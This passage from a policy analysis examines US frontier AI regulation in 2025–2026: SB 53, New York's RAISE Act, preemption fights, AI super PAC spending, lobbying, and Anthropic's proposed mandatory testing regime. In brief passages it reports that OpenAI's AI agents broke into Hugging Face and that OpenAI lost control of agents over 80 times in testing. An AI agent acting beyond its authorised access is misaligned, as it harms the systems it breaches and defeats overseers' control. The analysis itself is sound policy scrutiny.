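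The late amendments are probably why SB 53 did not cover the attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company. They narrowed several types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Without that condition, the attack would have been an obvious case of loss of control. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it.

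Outsiders could not tell how well companies were complying in other respects. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who was protected, so tips may be rare. The state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

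In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had previously opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A race to the top might eventually persuade a reluctant company to change its position, but a scandal of OpenAI's own making seems to have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

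California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 is supposed to punish misleading statements and failures to follow safety policies, but the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead.

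Those laws gave Bonta more options than SB 53 does. SB 53 allows the state to collect a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the attorney general seek a court order making a company change how it tests its models. Bonta's suit asks for such an order. This gives some support to Dickinson's argument that general law can deal with AI better than statutes written for it. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and had refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. A law requiring companies to report every loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have given him a list of those incidents without a subpoena.

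## The fight over blocking state laws and the money spent on it

Congress could override SB 53 and every similar state law with a single act. In 2025 opponents of state regulation tried to attach such a measure to a budget bill and then to a defence bill. When both attempts failed, President Trump signed an executive order against the state laws. The dispute then spread to election campaigns, where two networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars before the midterm elections of November 2026. One network received money from Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, and the other had backing from Anthropic.

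### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered nearly any law aimed at AI models or at software that makes decisions about people, and the bill set no federal rules to replace those laws. Senate procedure confines budget bills to fiscal matters, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving money from a $500 million broadband fund. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions and then backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

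The opposition was less solid than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and by the autumn Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach preemption to.

Supporters argued that companies sell the same model in every state, that a startup cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and that delay would help China. Opponents mostly objected that the ban would block state laws without federal rules to replace them. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency rule instead.

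A startup selling hiring software would have gained from the moratorium, because several states were regulating such software. But frontier safety laws mostly bind large companies, so blocking those laws would mainly have benefited companies like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, although Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

Congress also left preemption out of the defence bill, and on December 11 Trump signed the order. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and directed White House advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

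A president cannot repeal a state law by order; only Congress or a court can set one aside. But the prospect of a lawsuit or a lost grant may still make legislators hesitate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He defied the administration for months and won election to the state Senate.

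In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a preemption law. Congress had not passed one by the November elections, and by then Illinois had joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act the week after Trump's order, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it.

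| | Text passed in June 2025 | After Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 FLOP, and over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over 10^26 FLOP, and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
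| New state office | None | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul presented the amended bill as a common benchmark with California. This answered a fair complaint, because a company that had already prepared for SB 53 would have little more to do in New York. But the changes also removed most of what had made the bill stronger than SB 53, and it is hard to say how much of that was due to lobbying rather than a wish for consistency.

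Basing the exemption on revenue instead of spending also made it easier for well-funded challengers with few sales to qualify, as had happened with SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the weakened act, though by then OpenAI's president was funding a campaign to defeat its sponsor.

### Two networks and their donors

That campaign belonged to Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 as a $100 million effort to elect "candidates aligned with the pro-AI agenda", a phrase from its press release quoted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that the group backs candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

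Public First began a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) trace the money on both sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action; Amodei, $1 million |
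| Aim | Light regulation, and a federal law that overrides the states | Binding safety rules for frontier companies |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The restriction may have had little effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

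On the other side, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Some of Leading the Future's money is also hard for the public to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog believes this broke disclosure rules.

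### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York, as its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed at the time that Bores had not been close to the lead and that the attack gave him a boost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

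Bores came second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote and promised to pursue the same AI agenda, Fortune (2026) reported. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, and Public First had spent almost twice as much trying to prevent his defeat, although Lasher also supported AI regulation.

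The attack on Bores could still have succeeded if it had frightened other politicians. Sledge says the AI networks copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which used a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. A legislator who sees a colleague lose may drop a bill without the industry spending any more money. Nobody has measured how many did, but Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, reacted the opposite way. He told Curi that he started giving money to pro-regulation candidates because he feared a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence them. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack anyone else on the scale of its campaign against Bores.

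### The midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker Stan cites. A narrower count in Gage's guide totals $72.3 million, with $44.4 million spent by groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million by the Leading the Future side. These figures cover only reported spending for or against particular candidates, but they contradict a common belief that most of the money comes from opponents of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, said in October that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

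Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It lost all three of its competitive races, the most expensive in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

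The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

The simplest explanation for this pattern is party affiliation. Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). By the end of October, industry groups had spent $18.5 million backing Republicans and $11 million backing Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A network that picked its candidates at random within each party would have had similar results.

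Voters cared about AI to some extent. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that 56% of respondents in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though even more named corruption or the cost of living. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can oppose data centres because they are noisy and raise electricity bills without supporting safety frameworks, so these votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks of a law like SB 53.

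### Lobbying in Washington

In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to disclosures required by federal law and reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft had spent similar amounts in earlier years, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled.

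Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

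These sums are a small share of federal lobbying, which totaled $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. The $7.5 million is under 0.6% of that year's quarterly average. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was more than eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

The disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side the company took or what wording it wanted, so a million dollars spent strengthening a safety bill looks the same as a million spent weakening it. They also leave out lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where legislators settled the text of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The letters companies wrote about SB 1047 cost almost nothing and show much more clearly what each company wanted.

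### Influence that costs little

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, reports the channels of influence that 17 experts named. The experts most often named agenda-setting and advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management, such as choosing what to share with officials and what to withhold. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned the press.

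Interviews like these are good for learning how influence works, because the people involved see things that disclosure forms don't record, but interviews can't show how often it succeeds. More experts named agenda-setting than deference, but agenda-setting may only be easier to notice. The experts also spoke before either super PAC network existed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) measured one of these channels more directly, using 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to federal agencies. It tested the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than regulators can get elsewhere or have time to check.

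The results don't fit the theory well. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations made more than half of all self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses.

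But a company's most valuable information may be impossible to cite. If OpenAI describes an unpublished test of its own model, its comment will have no citation for the result, yet the regulator has no other source for it. The study also grouped all businesses together, so a hospital chain would count the same as a frontier developer, and it did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

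### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements or misleading omissions in it, so it should be more reliable than a blog post.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic as writing that it had advocated rules that could raise its compliance costs, limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Taken at face value, this is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic also warned that its political activity could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a passage that Stanciuc (2026) discusses as well in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

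Investors, though, sue over risks a company failed to mention and seldom over risks it mentioned unnecessarily, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A statement that regulation "could" slow Anthropic's growth commits the company to very little. It would still be true if Anthropic's executives privately expected regulation to hurt OpenAI more.

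Another of Anthropic's warnings to investors is better evidence of a commercial interest. The company said regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter demands than "less transparent competitors" faced. A law requiring competitors to publish the same things would remove that disadvantage. It would also fit defenders' description of a race to the top.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, points out that Anthropic was willing to have outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow its research only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI development. A rule that slowed everyone would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down by itself. A company that cared only about safety might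 also refuse to slow down alone, for the reason Anthropic gave in February when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

### What spending can prove

Suppose a donor spends s on politics and expects this to raise the chance of a favourable law by Δp. If V is what the law is worth to the donor, the spending makes sense only if

s ≤ Δp × V

If Anthropic thought its $40 million would raise the chance of the law it wanted by one percentage point, it must have valued that law at $4 billion or more. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, so the gifts are good evidence that both sides expect the rules to matter a great deal to them.

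But V can include anything the donor cares about. An investor may want higher returns, and an Anthropic researcher may want to prevent a catastrophe while also owning shares in the company. The amount donated is the same either way. That amount also depends partly on what the other side is doing. Public First was created to counter Leading the Future, and some of Public First's allies gave money for the same reason.

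The formula does not include the public's gain or loss. Philip Morris and the American Cancer Society both campaigned for the 2009 tobacco act, and nobody could have predicted from their budgets whether people would smoke less. With preemption, the result depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have put nothing in their place. A federal law with stronger duties and an agency able to enforce them could protect the public better than SB 53 does, even if Leading the Future paid for the campaign that produced it.

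## Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing

Until June 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked lawmakers to make AI companies publish more about their work. That month, in an essay by Amodei and a policy paper called the Advanced AI Framework, it asked them to require testing and to give the government legal power to block dangerous models. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

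### Why Anthropic stopped relying on transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. He bases this partly on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. If a company sets itself rigid requirements, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting them to produce the evidence for more exact rules later.

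Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He believes biological risks may follow soon, and that AI systems acting outside human control may come shortly after. He wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards.

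The proposal's timing fits what Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024, when it said detailed rules might make sense in two or three years. This is some evidence that the company did not invent its reasons to suit a new commercial interest. But its annualized revenue also rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A company of that size can easily afford to comply with rules that might have hurt it two years earlier, so the proposal's details are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its timing is.

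### What developers would have to do

Anthropic (2026) limits the framework to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A covered developer would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that it had done so
- publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model that is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards than its earlier ones
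- publish a report every six months on the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally
- engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment
- protect its models from theft, and test those defences
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that California and New York already required safety frameworks and system cards. The main additions would be the six-monthly risk reports and the evaluators. The standard for the reports is demanding as written, because an outsider who reads only the public version should reach roughly the same view of the risk as someone who has seen everything.

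The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would see the unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models and question the developer about them. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. The developer could stop the evaluator from revealing trade secrets but not from publishing criticism.

A company might look for the evaluator that asks the least of it, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose each of n evaluators would independently pass a dangerous model with probability p. A company that can try them all and keep the best result gets a pass with probability

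1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10% and five evaluators, the chance is 41%. If someone else picks the evaluator at random, it stays at 10%. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and, in high-stakes cases, assign the highly rated ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies. But these are options. The basic duty is to engage one qualified evaluator, and it doesn't stop the company from choosing which one.

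Anthropic took most of its definition of an incident from SB 53, which requires companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if someone is injured. Anthropic dropped the injury requirement for theft but kept it for loss of control. That gap became obvious in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so Anthropic's proposal, like SB 53, would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control.

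### When the government could block a model

Amodei writes in the essay that the government should be able to block a model. The framework recommends penalties for lying or skipping tests, but it only lists the blocking power under "possible approaches" and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

In the main approach, a government agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
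- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic gives no percentage, but 1% of its revenue at the August 2026 rate would be $650 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

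Read literally, Anthropic's framework is weaker than the FAA's rules for aircraft. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies it. An AI developer would not need permission for each model, and the evaluator would review a twice-yearly report rather than every release. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before anyone outside the company had judged it, and the government would act afterwards.

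Anthropic also wants limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to seek every remedy in court, with a faster procedure for emergencies, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal. The equal-treatment rule had some immediate relevance for Anthropic because the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model the same month.

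Anthropic asks Congress not to preempt state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, Anthropic says, the federal law should override only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

The proposal is the best evidence so far that Anthropic would accept a real burden. Anthropic asked for duties that no American law then imposed, fines tied to revenue, and a legal power that could delay its next model. A draft bill based on the framework leaked in October, and it shows in more detail what the company wanted in legal language.

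### Which companies the law would cover

The proposal would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, France's Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. Many of the compute figures are rough because companies seldom publish them.

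For newer models, a standard approximation gives the computation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the 10^25 threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters for K2's successor, which would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 was trained on. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 49 billion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which would need about 34 trillion tokens.

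The financial tests are easier to judge for the largest companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $24 billion in early 2026, according to Voronoi (2026), and Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by August. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia pass either test many times over. xAI trained the largest model on Epoch AI's list, which requires a large research budget.

| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Revenue or spending test? | Covered in late 2026? |
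|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| ByteDance, Huawei | Yes | Almost certainly | If the law reaches foreign developers |
| Alibaba | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably, on the same condition |
| Moonshot AI | Very probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
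| Inflection | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

So the law would cover six to eight American companies and perhaps three large Chinese ones, with a few smaller developers near the line.

Without the money test, the proposal would cover Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection and almost certainly Moonshot, and more companies over time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's identical threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's list averages 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the forecast implies between 37 and 111 developers, though the true number would be lower if the leading companies keep releasing several models a year.

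Without the computation test, the law would cover rich companies whether or not they trained a powerful model. A firm that sold $600 million of coding software built on Claude would have to assess that software for biological risks. The test is sensible, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep it, because such firms are Anthropic's customers.

The financial test would account for nearly all exemptions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By late 2026, a model could therefore reach the proposal's computation threshold and still be years behind the best models. SB 53's computation threshold is ten times as high. But Anthropic's revenue threshold was five times the one in its July 2025 transparency proposal.

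Companies are exempt until their annual revenue reaches $500 million or their research budget reaches $1 billion. This spares ordinary startups and even new laboratories with famous founders, such as Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started in August 2026. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, and Anthropic about 0.03%. The smaller company could afford this, but it is the kind that might become a serious competitor.

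### Trump's order and Hassabis's standards body

President Trump had chosen a voluntary system shortly before Anthropic published its proposal. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS. The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The law firm King & Spalding cites a Politico report that the White House withdrew the draft after Sacks, by then a former adviser, urged the president to reconsider. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed it, while OpenAI supported it.

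Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies could have afforded the review, so their opposition counts somewhat against the idea that large developers welcome oversight as a barrier to entry. The final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which fits corrosive capture better. But both versions were voluntary, so a company that found 90 days too long could have declined the review.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and they help choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing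 or approval before release.

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something between the two. His model, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year.

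| | Anthropic's framework | Trump's order | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary at first, then compulsory |
| Which models | Computation, plus the developer's revenue or spending | A classified test of hacking ability | Benchmark scores, updated regularly |
| Risks | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Cyber | Cyber, biological and others, including deception |
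| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | Federal agencies | An industry-funded body, working with federal agencies |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in several possible forms | No | Yes, once compulsory |

Hassabis's proposal would exempt every model below the frontier, however rich its developer, so it favors companies that are catching up more than Anthropic's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP does. But it would also give the regulated companies more influence, because they would fund the testing body and at first help it write the tests, although its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. He also expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", which could draw customers away from exempt companies.

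Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey were among those who endorsed the idea. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

Meanwhile, the voluntary system had raised similar concerns about who was included in the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework under the June order. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders did not know its thresholds or who the trusted partners were, and it apparently left out open-weight models. Smaller laboratories feared that customers would move to "government-approved"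 closed models. Adam Thierer of R Street called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

A voluntary scheme that imposes no costs on small companies can therefore still favour large ones. Secret rules also make it nearly impossible to check for capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires comparing the rules with the public interest. Anthropic's framework would at least have left a public record.

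### The argument of August 2026

The quarrel between Amodei and Sacks resumed on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Sacks called that expectation hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

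Baker's evidence is secondhand and anonymous, and Anthropic denied it on the record. Even if Amodei did boast about how large Anthropic will grow, that would be weak evidence about whom its proposed law would burden.

Amodei answered on X on August 15 that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", with tougher tests for the best models than for less advanced ones. Baker had also blamed him for the public's dislike of AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that people distrust companies and governments in general, and that advertising will not change their minds but "actually curing cancer" will.

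His claim about competitors is true of startups but doubtful for companies between startups and the frontier. He also overstated it by repeating his earlier mistake of saying that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies. The June framework does not set easier tests for covered companies that trail the frontier, and Nvidia would have to write the same reports as Anthropic.

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and said this would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

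Whether developers would have to queue for outside reviews depends on how many the coverage test includes. Ten covered developers, each with two risk reports a year, would need 20 reviews. Without the money test, the 2028 forecast would imply roughly 75 to 220 reviews a year. There are few qualified evaluators. The framework does not require developers to wait for approval of a model, so Sacks's objection applies more to Amodei's comparison with the FAA than to the framework itself. A shortage of evaluators could still cause delays, because the agency could punish a company whose evaluator had too little time.

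Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and he doubts that regulation is the main reason the car industry is concentrated. He writes that chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but that the public is still better off with the rules than without them. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content.

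The restaurant comparison proves little, because a cook can open a restaurant for a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. Cars are a closer comparison. Labelling rules also don't delay a model's release, so Kahn has not really answered Sacks on China. Amodei's own comparison with aircraft is more awkward for him than the restaurant or car comparison, because Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

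The technology adviser Eric Miller had made the accusation of regulatory capture at more length in July, in his Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He says Amodei's policies have three pillars: restrictions on open-source models, compulsory compliance frameworks and export controls on chips. Miller compares the result to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. He writes that Anthropic can afford complicated rules but "a ten-person start-up cannot".

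A ten-person startup would almost certainly be exempt from mandatory testing. Miller does not mention the thresholds, although Anthropic published them with the essay he quotes. His drug comparison would work better for a company like Moonshot, which sells a product close to the leaders' and may soon meet the thresholds. The effects on open-weight models and chip exports need separate evidence.

### Does computation concentrate the industry anyway?

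Amodei argued in his August post that AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do. Under the scaling laws, models improve predictably with more computation, so the companies that can buy the most computation gain an advantage.

The spending figures support his claim. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about another third, although Epoch AI cautions that their AI laboratories get only part of it.

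Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, or 2,000 times the $20 million assumed above for compliance. The compliance cost will make little difference to a challenger that cannot raise $40 billion a year.

 

This shows that the framework would add little to the existing barrier to competing at the very top. Catching up can be much cheaper. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with less than a third of the computation at which Anthropic's proposed rules would apply. Compliance costs and delays matter more to a company that competes by spending less.

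Concentration also makes capture easier. In Stigler's account, firms had to organise before they could win anything from the state, and eight companies can organise more easily than eighty. If Amodei is right about computation, the regulator will always face a few very rich companies that know more than it does, which is a reason to design it carefully.

### One regulator or several

Dean Ball, the policy writer who criticised SB 1047, argues that a single regulator is easier to capture than private ones that compete under government supervision. In his essay, Amodei writes that he would accept either a government agency that tests models itself or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

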